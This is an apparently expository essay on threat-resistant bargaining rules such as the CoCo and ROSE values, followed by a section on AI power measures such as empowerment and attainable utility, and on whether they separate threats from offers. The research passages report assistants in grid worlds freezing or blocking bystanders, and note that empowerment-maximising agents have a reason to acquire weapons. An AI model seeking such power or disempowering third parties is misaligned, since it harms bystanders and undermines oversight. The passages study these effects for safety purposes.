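| Help | 17 | −13 | 13 |
| Harm | −21 | 29 | −29 |

The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", adds the best result of the first game to the result of the second when both sides play it optimally. Bob gets 17 + 29 = 46 and Alice gets 17 − 29 = −12, as in Nash's theory. The competitive game never takes place and only determines how much Alice pays for Help.

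*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2011) gives an example in which two hot-dog vendors each choose between a beach with 200 customers and an airport with 80. The first vendor makes $3 per customer and the second makes $1, and they split the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without cooperation, both go to the beach and make $300 and $100. If the second went to the airport, they would make $680 in total. The CoCo value starts with half of that total, $340, for each vendor. In the competitive game both choose the beach, where the first vendor leads by $200, so half of that lead is added to the first vendor's share and subtracted from the second's. The first vendor therefore gets $440 and the second gets $240, which means the first pays the second $160 to go to the airport.

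Although that arrangement seems reasonable between competitors, the formula treats a weapon the same way as a hot-dog cart. *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions?? (3/2)*, Diffractor's first attempt at a repair, considers a player who gains an option that costs nothing to use and that the other player would pay $1,000 to avoid. The option widens the gap between their payoffs in the competitive game by $1,000. Under the CoCo value, a player receives half of that gap, so the option's owner can demand $500. The owner can get this money without using the option, which gives every player a reason to invent more harmful ones.

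*Cooperative Equilibrium* (2014) describes a rival value that replaces the result of the competitive game with the most each player can get when the other tries to minimize their payoff. Bob can hold Alice to −50, and she can't stop him from getting 10 by Resting, so he gets (34 + 10 + 50)/2 = 47. This is 1 more than he gets under the CoCo value, because this formula doesn't subtract the 2 he would lose by harming her.

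### The axiom that rewards Harm

Kalai and Kalai showed that only the CoCo value satisfies five conditions:

- Pareto optimality: the players' values add up to the largest possible total.
- Payoff dominance: a player who does better than the other in every outcome also has the higher value.
- Shift invariance: adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's value.
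- Redundancy: a new action that is equivalent to a random mixture of old ones changes nothing.
- Monotonicity: gaining an action never lowers a player's value.

None of them mentions threats, yet they lead to 46 for Bob. The argument in *Engineering Cooperation in Two-Player Strategic Games* (Kalai and Kalai, 2010) begins by shifting the payoffs so that the CoCo value is zero for both players. For Alice and Bob, that means adding 12 to each of her payoffs and subtracting 46 from each of his. Help then gives them 42 and −42, Rest gives 12 and −36, and Harm gives −38 each.

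Alice is never behind Bob in this shifted game, so by payoff dominance (extended to ties) she gets at least as much as he does. To show that he also gets at least as much as she does, suppose that Bob loses Rest and Help, but that the two can agree to raise their payoffs equally until the total reaches the best that the original game allowed. This adds nothing to what they could already do by contract. They can now move from Harm to zero each, and since neither is ever ahead, each has a value of zero. By monotonicity, giving Rest and Help back to Bob can't lower his value. He therefore gets at least zero, which is 46 on the original scale, and the limit on the total leaves Alice with −12.

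*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* locates the problem in monotonicity. Alice might pay a great deal to someone whom nature had locked into harming her. Monotonicity requires her to pay as much to someone who could just as well Rest, even though that doesn't follow from the first case. Similarly, in Chicken, a sensible opponent swerves if the other car has never had a steering wheel. Once the other driver has a wheel, the opponent can reasonably ask him to swerve some of the time, so the extra option can leave that driver worse off.

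Kalai and Kalai knew that monotonicity fails in games without agreements. They defended it as a principle for an arbitrator, who should want people to reveal their options because a new option may increase the total. This is a good reason to reward Bob for being able to Help, which raises the total from 10 to 34, but not for being able to Harm, which doesn't raise it.

The CoCo value offers Alice one protection, since it never gives a player less than she could guarantee for herself. But because Bob is free to harm her, she can guarantee only −50.

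### Falling back on an equilibrium

Diffractor's first idea was to take a fallback seriously only if the players would want to carry it out, so the fallback should be a Nash equilibrium. This excludes Harm, which the original Bob would not want to carry out. The players then move to the outcome with the largest total and share the improvement over the fallback equally.

This works well for the original Bob. He Rests if talks fail, so Alice pays the honest price of 18 and he ends with 22.

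But many games have several equilibria. The version of Chicken described earlier has two equilibria in which only one player Dares, and that player gets 5 while the other gets 1. The total of 6 is already the highest possible, so the players have no improvement to share. Alice therefore gets 5 or 1 depending on which equilibrium they choose as the fallback, so they are still in their original dispute over who gets to Dare.

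*Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* prefers correlated equilibria, in which the players may follow a shared random signal, such as a traffic light, as long as neither would gain by disobeying it. A computer can find these much more easily than ordinary equilibria, and mixing two of them always gives another correlated equilibrium. Both properties make the mathematics more convenient, but using correlated equilibria leaves even more fallbacks to choose from. In Chicken, Alice's share could be anything from 1 to 5. With more than two players, we would also have to know what a group could earn on its own, which depends on whether everyone else cooperates or fights.

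One reader also objected that if equilibria set the fallback, players have a reason to change their own preferences before they bargain, like Bob in the earlier case, who teaches himself to enjoy harming people. Another suggestion was to use as the fallback whatever actually happens when talks fail. That outcome is hard to observe when talks succeed, so it would have to be inferred from past failures.

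Even when there is only one equilibrium, a tiny change in Bob's tastes can have a huge effect. Suppose that Alice can only pay, so that his fallback is simply whatever he likes best. If Harm brings him 9.99, he would Rest, and he gets 22. If Harm brings him 10.01, he would Harm her, and he gets

(34 + 10.01 + 50)/2 = 47.005.

A two-cent difference in how much he enjoys harming Alice is worth about 25 to him. She would find it hard to measure his tastes that precisely, and he could easily exaggerate them.

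### Paying Bob what he could have had anyway

The ROSE value avoids the jump by giving up the equal split. In the earlier case where Alice can only pay, she knows that Bob can get 10 by doing what he likes best, so she proposes that he Help instead and promises to bring him up to 10. (A cent more would give him a positive reason to agree.) Helping leaves him with 4, so she pays him 6. He ends with 10 and she with 24.

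In general, when only Bob can act, he gets the largest payoff he could have without her, max *B*, and she gets the rest of the largest total, max(*A* + *B*) − max *B*. Harm doesn't affect either number as long as Bob likes it less than Resting:

| Bob's payoff from Harm | Bob's CoCo value | Bob's share with his favorite action as fallback | Bob's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Harm available | 22 | 22 | 10 |
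| 8 | 46 | 22 | 10 |
| 9.99 | 46.995 | 22 | 10 |
| 10.01 | 47.005 | 47.005 | 10.01 |
| 12 | 48 | 48 | 12 |

The Bob who gets 12 from harming Alice receives 8 from her for Helping, instead of 6, because she has to make up for the pleasure he gives up. But he gains nothing beyond that pleasure, however badly he could hurt her. Under the non-response test, his demand for money counted as an offer, and he could charge nearly everything that safety was worth to her. The kinder Bob, who gets 12 from Helping, also ends with 12. Alice pays him nothing, since he would have helped her anyway, whereas under Nash's formula he could charge 14.

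### The proof

Diffractor proved that when Alice can only pay, this is the only division that satisfies five conditions. Three are familiar: the players reach the largest total, redundant actions change nothing, and Bob never loses by gaining an action. The fourth is that each player gets at least what they can guarantee on their own. The fifth, threat resistance, is that a player's power to destroy payoffs without losing anything themselves has no effect on the result.

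The proof starts with a different game and changes it into Bob's game. Suppose first that Bob can only Help or press a button that gives Alice 24 and himself 10. Alice can guarantee herself 24 by refusing to pay, because both of Bob's actions give her at least that much. Bob can guarantee himself 10 by pressing the button. Their payoffs can total at most 34, so Alice must get exactly 24 and Bob exactly 10.

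If Bob then gets a gun that can destroy any amount of either player's payoff, whatever else he does, the result stays the same by threat resistance.

Adding Rest and Harm to his options also changes nothing, because both actions are redundant. He could already produce the result of Rest by pressing the button and destroying 24 of Alice's payoff, and the result of Harm by destroying 74 of hers and 2 of his own.

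Finally, removing the gun and the button leaves the original game. Bob has lost actions, so he can't get more than 10. He can still guarantee 10 by Resting, so he gets exactly 10, and Alice gets the other 24.

The proof does use monotonicity, the axiom that *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??* had identified as the problem, but only for Bob, and only while Alice has no actions of her own. The argument for the CoCo value also needs games in which Alice can give or withhold consent. Once both players can act, the ROSE value no longer guarantees that a new action helps the player who gains it.

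### When both players can act

To extend the rule, Diffractor imagined that one player moves first. Suppose that it is Alice. For each thing she might do, Bob has a response that is best for him and a response that produces the largest total. She can pay him just enough to choose the second, and keep the difference. Let *S*_Alice be the most she can extract in this way:

*S*_Alice = the largest value, over her actions, of [max(*A* + *B*) − max *B*],

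where both maximums are over Bob's responses. *S*_Bob is the same with the roles reversed. If *M* is the largest total in the whole game, the player who moves second gets whatever is left of *M*. Tossing a coin for the first move gives them, on average,

Alice: (*M* + *S*_Alice − *S*_Bob)/2
Bob: (*M* + *S*_Bob − *S*_Alice)/2.

This formula has the same form as the CoCo value, but a player's lead is now how much more they can extract by going first than the other player can. For the original Bob, *M* is 34. If Alice goes first, she can extract 34 − 10 = 24. If Bob goes first, she has no response to choose, so he can extract only his own best payoff, 10. The formula gives her (34 + 24 − 10)/2 = 24 and him 10, as before. In Chicken, each player could extract 5 by going first, so each gets 3, and they don't have to choose between equilibria.

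Under this formula, the first hot-dog vendor pays the second only $40, compared with $160 under the CoCo value. If the first vendor claims the beach, the second can make $100 there or $80 at the airport, so it will move for $20. The first vendor then makes $580 and the second $100. If the second vendor claims the beach, the first could make $300 by going there too. The second can pay the first to go to the airport instead, and keep $140. The first can then offer to pay for the beach, leaving the second with the same $140 and keeping $540. Averaging the two cases gives the first vendor $560 and the second $120. The second vendor gets much less than under the CoCo value because the formula gives little weight to the power to spoil someone else's trade, even though competing at the beach is ordinary business.

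A method similar to Yudkowsky's rule for sometimes rejecting unfair terms gives the same figures. Each vendor considers the result of moving first fair and refuses to let the other get more than the other's share of that result. The second vendor then gets at most $100 and the first at most $540, which wastes $40 of the possible $680. They agree to split that $40 equally, so each gains $20.

The player who moves second can see the probabilities behind the first player's choice, but not the choice itself. To see why, suppose Bob says heads or tails, and Alice says heads, tails or "pass". He pays her 1 if they match, she pays him 1 if they differ, and he pays her 0.5 if she passes. If he chooses by tossing a coin, she can average no more than 0.5. But if she could see how the coin landed, she would win 1 whenever she went second. Her average over the two orders of play would be 0.75, so Bob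 would do worse than he could guarantee by himself.

### Buttons that destroy

The destruction game is the formal test of threat resistance. It gives every player one button for each player in the game. Pressing a button destroys some of the targeted player's payoff without otherwise reducing the presser's own, and a player can do it along with any other action. The buttons can differ in strength, and Diffractor told a reader that one player can have a powerful button while another has one that does nothing. The ROSE value is the same for any finite button strengths.

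This is because the formula lets Alice extract the difference between the largest total payoff and the best Bob can do for himself. If she presses a button that destroys 100 of Bob's payoff, both amounts fall by 100, so the difference doesn't change. The player with the $1,000 button earns nothing from it instead of $500. In the earlier case of the button that costs $500 to press, both people keep their $10,000, whereas Nash's formula gave the button's owner $14,750.

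The ROSE value is also continuous, so a player who slightly enjoys pressing such a button gets only slightly more. This is useful if Alice can't measure Bob's tastes exactly.

### Threats with conditions attached

The buttons in the destruction game do the same damage whatever the other player does, whereas most real threats are meant to hurt someone only if she makes the choice the threatener wants to prevent.

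Suppose Alice can open a market stall on North Street or South Street. North Street is worth 20 to her and nothing to Bob. South Street is worth 5 to her and would bring 10 of extra trade to his shop. At first Bob can do nothing. Alice opens on North Street, and the ROSE value gives her 20 and him nothing.

Now suppose Bob can set a trap, at no cost to himself, that wrecks any stall on North Street. Alice would lose 100 if her stall were wrecked. If Bob moves first and sets the trap, Alice's best response is to open on South Street, and they each get 10. If Alice moves first, she still gets 20 and Bob gets nothing. Averaging the two cases gives Bob 5 and Alice 15. So Alice opens on North Street and pays Bob 5 not to set the trap.

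If the trap would do her 1,000 in harm instead of 100, Bob would still get 5. His reward is half of what he would gain if she gave in, however badly he could hurt her, so he has no reason to make the trap more destructive than it needs to be to drive her to South Street. He still has a reason to build one, which is why Diffractor called the property "threat resistance" and not "threat immunity".

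One reader questioned whether a bargaining rule should ignore conditional threats. If you can steal my gold and I can defend it, my defense hurts you only if you try to steal. A rule that ignored my defense would favor the thief. The trap on North Street has the same structure as this defense, so the formula can't reward one and ignore the other unless someone first decides who owns the gold.

### The baker's profit

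The rule that protects Alice from robbery also disadvantages honest sellers. Another reader described a baker who has made bread and can either give it to Alice or throw it away. Because he gets nothing by throwing it away, Alice pays only a cent for it under the ROSE value.

The reader suggested that the baker phone her before he bakes. If the ingredients cost $1, she would have to agree to pay $1.01. If there is only a 50% chance that she will want the bread, she could pay $2.02 when she does. This covers his costs, but he still makes almost no profit, however much she values the bread. The original Bob is in the same position, since he gets 6 for help that costs him 6.

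Kalai and Kalai motivate the CoCo value with a more extreme example, in which one player can give up $1 to bring the other $101. Under the CoCo value, the second player pays the first $51, so both end up $50 better off. Under the ROSE value, the payment is $1 and the first player gains nothing. The ROSE value never gives a player more than the best payoff available to them before any payments. This cap limits what threateners and benefactors alike can collect.

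The result is different if we describe the sale as a bargaining game, in which nothing happens unless both sides agree to the terms. Alice could demand Help from Bob for as little as 6, since he would refuse any lower price, and Bob could demand as much as 30. The ROSE rule for bargaining games sets the price halfway between these demands, at 18, which is also Nash's answer.

The two descriptions differ because in a bargaining game Bob can name a price and stick to it. We can give him this power in the earlier game by counting payments and conditional plans as actions. If he moves first with "Help for 30, otherwise Rest", Alice gets at most 0 and he can get the whole 34. If she moves first, he still gets 10. His average is 22, so the honest seller gets his profit back.

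But if conditional plans count as actions, so does "Help for 80, otherwise Harm". Alice can then get no more than −50, so by moving first Bob can extract 34 + 50 = 84. His average rises to 47, more than the 46 he gets from the CoCo value. The limit on his payoff no longer protects her, because payments are now part of the game and he can demand more money by threatening worse harm. The ROSE value keeps the robber's profit at zero only if the list of actions excludes the kind of commitment that sellers normally use. Someone could keep the seller's plan on the list and remove the robber's, but they would need a way to tell the two apart.

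### What the disagreement point can still do

The bargaining version gives the disagreement point a smaller role than Nash did. Suppose Alice and Bob are dividing ten days' use of a cabin, can't pay each other, and each want as many days as possible. If they can't agree, neither uses the cabin. Each could demand all ten days, and they settle on five each.

Now suppose that a failure to agree would also leave Alice worse off by the equivalent of 100 days. Nash's formula maximizes (*a* + 100) × *b*, where *a* and *b* are Alice's and Bob's numbers of days and add up to ten, so it gives Bob all ten. The ROSE rule still gives them five each, because the most Bob can demand is still ten days. But if Alice could insist on four days without an agreement, Bob could demand no more than six, and they would settle on seven days for her and three for him. Under this rule, an outside option helps its owner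 by limiting what the other side can demand. Making the other side's fallback worse helps only if it allows a larger demand, as it does when Bob can demand money.

Every solution under this rule is at least as good for both players as tossing a coin and letting the winner choose any outcome that wouldn't make the loser walk away. Nash's solution doesn't always meet this standard, as the cabin example shows. *Nash bargaining with a nondeterministic threat* (Soileau, 2008) had already used such a coin toss as the fallback itself, but required the winner to make the loser better off whenever the winner could do so without becoming worse off. This directly rules out harm that gains the winner nothing, though it would not restrain a winner who enjoyed doing harm.

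Without money, however, the rule can have more than one solution. It needs an exchange rate between the two players' payoffs, and it uses the rate at which they could trade payoffs at the point of agreement. Because that rate depends on the agreement, several agreements can each be halfway between the players' demands when measured at their own rates. Diffractor suggested that the players bargain again over which one to choose. Each round should guarantee them more than the last, so that they soon have very little left to argue about, but Diffractor did not prove this.

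### The bomb in the group house

For more than two players, Diffractor first tried Harsanyi's method, but calculated each coalition's worth using the two-player ROSE value. Each player then gets the average amount they contribute when players join in random order.

This failed in an example where the players are a bomb and the residents of a group house. The bomb counts as a player because it has preferences. It gets 0 if it explodes and −1 if it doesn't. Each resident values the house at far more than 1 and gets 0 if the bomb explodes, so one of them should pay the bomb 1 not to explode.

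The first method gives the bomb too little to stop it from exploding. Whichever team has the bomb must keep it quiet, so the team is usually worse off by 1 when the bomb joins. The exceptions are when it joins first or last. With nine residents and the bomb, there are ten places in the order, and the bomb is in one of the eight middle places four times in five, so its value is −0.8. It explodes because it can get 0 by doing so.

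The solution was to stop treating coalitions as single players. In the final version, the players move in a random order. Each player claims the increase in what the group so far can extract, after allowing for the smallest payments that would keep the later players cooperating. Averaging over all orders gives the ROSE (Random-Order Surplus Extraction) value. Everyone now gets at least what they could guarantee alone, so the bomb gets 0. The rule is still threat-resistant, although the proof that no other rule works covers only the case where Alice can't act.

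If many players can't pay each other, we again need exchange rates between their payoffs. A general equilibrium in this setting is an outcome that maximizes the weighted total of everyone's payoffs and also gives each player the value the bargaining rule assigns them at those weights. Diffractor proved that such outcomes exist for a wide class of rules, but the ROSE value falls outside it. The proof requires that a player whose payoffs have zero weight still gets a positive value if they can help others. The ROSE value gives such a player only the minimum, which shrinks to zero. It was therefore still unproved that a general equilibrium always exists under the ROSE value.

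### Looking for a stronger rule

After publishing the ROSE value, Diffractor announced in a comment a possible successor that would handle conditional threats, then found that it didn't. In a later note in the same comment, Diffractor mentioned a different candidate that "provably evades" the problem but still needed much work. The posts Diffractor had listed by December 2024 cover topics such as decision theory and robust optimization, but none describes this rule. Without a description, nobody can check whether the rule would protect Alice from the trap on North Street and still let her defend her gold.

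Diffractor also left open whether the ROSE value could reward private information as the CoCo value does. The CoCo value covers games in which one player knows something the other doesn't, and learning more never lowers a player's value. In one example from Kalai and Kalai, a hot-dog seller who can predict the weather expects $10.30 without an agreement and $55 under the CoCo value, because his forecasts help the two sellers choose their locations.

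Later work on the CoCo value has kept its reward for threats. *Learning Strategic Value and Cooperation in Multi-Player Stochastic Games through Side Payments* compares two ways of extending the value to games that move from one state to another. The two extensions always give the same result for two players but can differ for three or more, and only one keeps the weakened axiom of balanced threats.

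*Sequential Pricing Mechanisms for Surplus Division* (2026), a paper on collective decisions, comes closer to the ROSE value's starting point. It describes two measures of what a player is worth alone. The first is her payoff from her favorite alternative, as if she could choose for everyone. With Bob's three actions as the alternatives, this is 30 for Alice and 10 for Bob. These add up to 40, which is 6 more than the possible total of 34, so each gives up 3, leaving Alice with 27 and Bob with 7. Harm makes no difference because it is nobody's favorite. But Bob can get 10 by Resting, so he would never accept 7. The measure suits collective decisions, such as where to build a road, better than decisions about what one person does.

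The second measure is a player's average payoff over all the alternatives, as if someone picked one at random. With only Rest and Help on the list, the averages are 15 for Alice and 7 for Bob, and sharing the remaining 12 equally gives them 21 and 13. Adding Harm lowers Alice's average to about −6.7, and they end up with 10 and 24. Bob gains 11 without committing to anything, only because Harm is on the list.

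## Could these tools add coercion to empowerment and attainable utility? Work from 2005 to 2026

Bargaining theorists measure Bob's options by what he can get for them. AI researchers have developed more general measures of what an agent's options let it do, partly to build agents that explore their surroundings and to stop agents from becoming too powerful. Two of the best known are empowerment and attainable utility. In their original forms, both can give Bob the same score for robbing Alice as for selling her something, although attainable utility already includes a baseline.

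### What the two measures count

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, wanted a measure of control that would apply equally to a bacterium near some sugar, a chimpanzee in a social group and a person with money in the bank. They couldn't simply count an agent's possible actions, because different actions may have the same effect. Instead they treated the agent as sending messages to itself through the world: it acts, and some time later its own sensors register the result. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel, meaning the most information that the actions could carry:

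*E* = max *I*(*A*; *S*).

Here *A* is a sequence of actions, *S* is what the agent senses after the last of them, and *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits of information that *S* gives about *A*. The maximum is over every way of choosing the actions. An agent with eight actions that lead to eight distinguishable results has 3 bits of empowerment. If the results look alike in pairs, it has 2 bits, and if nothing it does affects what it senses, it has none. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that, in a world without chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable courses that events could take.

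Empowerment is a maximum over all possible mixes of actions, including actions the agent would never choose. Salge, Glackin and Polani explain in *Empowerment – an Introduction* (2013) that the mix that achieves this maximum is not how an agent seeking empowerment would behave. Refusing to hand money to an armed robber and getting shot therefore counts as an option like any other.

The attainable-utility penalty came from a different concern. Designers may give an AI the wrong reward function, and by the time they notice, it may have broken something they can't replace. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, proposed penalizing an agent for changing what it could achieve. The designers supply a list of extra goals. For each goal *i*, *Q*_i(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could expect for that goal if it took action *a* in situation *s* and then did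 its best. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*_i(*s*, *a*) − *Q*_i(*s*, ∅)|.

The agent then maximizes

*R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* × Penalty(*s*, *a*) / Σ *Q*_i(*s*, ∅),

where *R* is its ordinary reward and a larger *λ* makes it more cautious. The division stops the units of the extra goals from affecting the result. The goals can be random, because an action that ruins one plan tends to ruin many others. In small grid worlds, as few as five random goals were enough to make the agent avoid side effects that nobody had told it about.

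### The same score for a robbery and a sale

Suppose Bob can end up with 24 either by selling Help for 20 or by demanding 14 for not harming Alice. If what he can do next depends only on his resources, his empowerment afterwards is the same in both cases.

Bob's attainable utility is also the same for the sale and the robbery. Suppose there is a single extra goal, whose value is whatever Bob has, and the opportunity will pass if he does nothing. The penalty is |24 − 10| = 14 in both cases, or 1.4 after dividing by the 10 he gets by Resting. If he could make the same proposal tomorrow, the penalty would almost disappear, because doing nothing today would only delay him by a day and his ability to rob Alice would be part of the baseline.

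The penalty can still protect people indirectly. In one of Turner and colleagues' grid worlds, the agent can bump into a person and remove them from the grid, which changes how well it could achieve its random goals. But when a threat succeeds, nobody gets hurt, so the only change left to penalize is the transfer of money.

Looking at Alice's options doesn't help much in telling a threat from an offer. Whether Bob is robbing her or selling to her, she can pay or refuse, and each choice has a different result, so she has one bit of empowerment.

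A threat does lower the count of options when the threatened harm would leave the target with fewer of them. Suppose Alice first pays or refuses and then, if she is alive, does one of eight things. If nobody threatens her, there are 16 possible results, or 4 bits. If a robber will kill her for refusing, there are 8 results after a payment and 1 after a refusal, for a total of 9, or about 3.2 bits. But the total is also 9 if a company is selling her a drug she needs to stay alive. The robber has lowered her empowerment from 4 bits and the company has raised it from 0, so to tell the threat from the offer we still need to know what she would have had otherwise.

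Bob's empowerment is higher if he can do Harm. If he can only Rest or Help, he can bring about two results and has 1 bit of empowerment. Adding Harm gives him three results, or about 1.6 bits. An agent told to maximize its empowerment therefore has a reason to acquire a weapon, even one it never expects to use.

### Whose baseline?

The attainable-utility penalty compares an action with doing nothing, the kind of comparison philosophers since Nozick have used to define threats. But it compares Bob's prospects, not Alice's. Turner and colleagues also found that "doing nothing" can mean several things. They considered the agent's starting state, the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted, and the state that would follow if the agent did nothing at the present step.

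Suppose Bob changed the locks on Alice's house last night and now wants 40 for the new key. Being locked out is worth −50 to her. Applied to Alice, the first two definitions would set her baseline at 0, so Bob would be threatening her. The last would set it at −50 because she is already locked out, so he would be making her an offer.

To explain why they preferred the last definition, Turner and colleagues describe a robot that earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. If the baseline is a world in which the robot never acted, the robot is penalized for as long as the vase survives, so it may collect its reward and then throw the vase away. Comparing only the present step removes this incentive to undo good work. It also makes Bob's new locks part of the situation he is entitled to start from.

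Later work has kept the choice open. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) uses a baseline policy meant to exclude outcomes that the agent did not cause, but the designers have to supply that policy. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts *λ* while the agent is running, to limit how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. It also lets the designers replace the *Q*-values with any scores they choose. They could presumably use Alice's prospects as the scores, but the original penalty it builds on still uses the agent's own.

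### Measures for more than one agent

Jacob Stavrianos, working with Turner, defined a player's power as the reward she could expect from her best action, averaged over the goals she might have, with the other players' strategies held fixed. Two chess beginners both have a lot of power in this sense, since either could win by exploiting the other's mistakes. If the players' rewards always add up to the same total, the sum of their powers is at least that total, and equals it only at a Nash equilibrium.

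Under this definition, Bob's power depends on how Alice responds to pressure. If she would pay 40 to anyone who threatened her, he could get 50, and if she never pays, he can get only 10. But the players choose at the same time, so neither can respond to the other's move. A modeler could include "Harm unless she pays" as a single action, alongside "Help if she pays", and the definition would treat both the same way.

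*Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) extends the older empowerment measure to groups. It still uses the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to what it later senses, but the modeler can choose which parts of the future each agent is trying to control. If the parts chosen for Bob include Alice's health, being able to injure her adds to his empowerment.

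The work of Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham comes closer to what a theory of coercion needs, because they measure the power of the people affected by an AI, and they represent commitments. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham 2026), a person's power is

*I* = log₂ Σ *C*_g^*ζ*,

where *C*_g is the probability that she would reach goal *g* if she pursued it, reduced for delay. They suggest setting *ζ* at 2, which gives more weight to goals she can reach reliably.

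Suppose Alice might want to stay unharmed, to keep her money, or to do both. Ignoring delay, she can attain any of these three goals when Bob makes his offer, so her power is log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. Under his threat she can stay unharmed or keep her money but not both, so her power is 1 bit. The measure therefore separates the offer from the threat here, but this result depends on the list of goals. One of Heitzig and Potham's axioms is that power depends on how reliably she can attain her possible goals, not on which goals they are. If the goals are instead all the complete outcomes, including "keeps her money and gets hurt", she can attain two of them under either proposal, so her power is 1 bit in both cases.

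An earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham 2025), treats commitments most clearly. A robot commits itself by removing some of its later options, and people in the model plan for the worst action that remains. The robot can therefore make conditional commitments, for example by labeling its buttons with what it will do if someone presses them. The mathematics would also allow the label "Pay 40 or I Harm you".

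Measured from the worst case, that threat would even seem to help Alice. If Bob has committed himself to nothing, a cautious Alice expects Harm whatever she does, so she expects −90 if she pays 40 and −50 if she refuses. After the threat, she expects −40 if she pays and −50 if she refuses. In this model, a commitment can never lower these worst-case figures. Heitzig and Potham use the worst case only to predict how people will behave, and they calculate people's power from what the robot would actually do. They wanted to give the robot a reason to make its behavior predictable, not to tell threats from promises.

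They also want the robot to avoid concentrating power. Under the inequality setting they chose in 2025, if two people each have a single two-way choice, nothing the robot gives one of them can make up for taking away the other's choice. Such a robot would be reluctant to help Bob remove Alice's last choice, and equally reluctant if she were about to lose it to him in fair competition. The 2026 paper leaves for future research how one person's abilities affect another's power, which would cover Bob and Alice's case.

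Ruiz-Serra and colleagues compared this kind of power with empowerment and with goal revelation, or how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. They proved that revelation can't exceed empowerment, and that a person's power to attain her goals puts a lower limit on revelation. In simulations, the three scores were correlated but were highest in the same state only about half the time.

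A robbery can raise goal revelation. Suppose Alice cares only about her safety or only about her money, and an observer thinks the two equally likely. If Bob leaves her alone, she keeps her money in either case and the observer learns nothing. If he robs her, she pays when she cares about safety and refuses when she cares about money, so the observer learns one bit. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that any of these quantities would be a safe objective by itself. Their model has only one robot and one human.

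### Helping one person at another's expense

Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, added a third party. An AI assistant helps a user in a grid world that also contains a bystander. The assistant disempowers the bystander if

*J*(reference assistant) − *J*(trained assistant) > 0,

where *J* is the bystander's empowerment added up over an episode, with later steps counting for less. This is empowerment without the maximum: it measures the influence of the actions the bystander actually takes.

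The experiments used a five-by-five grid with boxes that could block people's way, and 100 random layouts for each of four sets of assistant abilities. Yang and colleagues trained one group of assistants to increase the user's empowerment and another to infer the user's goal and help with it. The weakest assistants could only push boxes next to them, while the strongest could move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps. The assistants disempowered the bystander in 27 to 96 percent of layouts, depending on their abilities and objective.

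The highest and lowest rates of disempowerment both came from assistants that could freeze the bystander. Those that inferred the user's goal disempowered the bystander in 96 percent of layouts, compared with 27 percent for those that increased the user's empowerment. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistants treated the bystander's movements as interference, while the others already assumed that the bystander would move at random.

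The reference assistant in these experiments acts at random, which affects what counts as disempowerment. In one layout, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant doesn't move the box. This counts as disempowering the bystander, because a random assistant would sometimes have moved it. It wouldn't count if the baseline were no assistant. Similarly, a random assistant that can freeze people will presumably do so sometimes, so the baseline includes some freezing.

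The bystander can't be threatened, because it follows a fixed policy and doesn't adapt to what the assistant might do. The formula also leaves out consent, although Yang and colleagues introduce the problem with bystanders "who never consented to being affected by the system". Someone who accepted money to stand still for an hour would lose as many bits as someone frozen against her will.

Yang and colleagues also tried adding the bystander's empowerment to the assistant's objective. In the 106 layouts where the assistant had disempowered the bystander, this increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. The user earned less reward as a result. The new objective weighted the two people equally, but they point out that no way of setting the weights is obviously correct.

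### Three constructed tests

Some pieces of a coercion test already exist. *Be Considerate* (2021) rewards an agent for how well other agents could do in the future. One version caps each other agent's contribution to that reward at its starting level, so the agent earns nothing extra for making anyone better off. In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyze a related condition called non-obstruction, which requires that switching on an AI not make a person less able to achieve any of a set of goals. Both ideas concern the target's prospects, but neither compares what she gets by complying with what she gets by refusing.

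Three additions can be constructed by combining these measures with the tools of bargaining theory. They are illustrations and not published methods.

The **no-action test** compares *b*, the most Alice could attain after refusing Bob's proposal, with *n*, the most she could attain if he did nothing. Bob is making a threat if *b* < *n*. If the test instead used the most she could attain whether she refused or accepted, it would miss the threat in a throffer, which combines a threat with an offer. The test should count only decreases, because Turner's absolute differences would also penalize Bob for improving her prospects.

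The **non-response test** is the same except that *n* is what she could attain if Bob knew that she would never respond to pressure.

The **button requirement** applies threat resistance to the measure of Bob's power. If Bob gains a button that destroys some of Alice's utility at no loss to himself, his measured power should stay the same. Empowerment fails this requirement, because a button he can press along with Rest, Help or Harm doubles the number of possible results from three to six, which raises his empowerment by one bit. The ROSE value satisfies the requirement.

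Six cases show how the additions differ. The robber and the seller are the original Bob. The others have these payoffs:

- The rescuer will pull Alice out of a river for 100. Drowning is worth −1,000 to her, and the rescue costs him 5 in effort.
- The polluter's factory earns him 30 and does 50 of damage to Alice. He will shut it down for 40.
- The striker works for Alice. At his present wage, his work is worth 60 to her and 25 to him. Striking would give her 0 and him 15, and he demands a raise of 10.
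- In the last case, Bob will reward Carol for a choice that hurts Alice unless Alice pays him 2.

| Case | Alice if she refuses | No-action baseline | Non-response baseline | Bob if she accepts | Bob's ROSE value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robber | −50 | 0: threat | 0: threat | 50 | 10 |
| Seller | 0 | 0: offer | 0: offer | 24 | 10 |
| Paid rescuer | −1,000 | −1,000: offer | −1,000: offer | 95 | 0 |
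| Profitable polluter | −50 | 0: threat | −50: offer | 40 | 30 |
| Striker | 0 | 0: offer | 60: threat | 35 | 25 |
| Reward to a third party | 6 | 10: threat | 10: threat | 2 | 0 |

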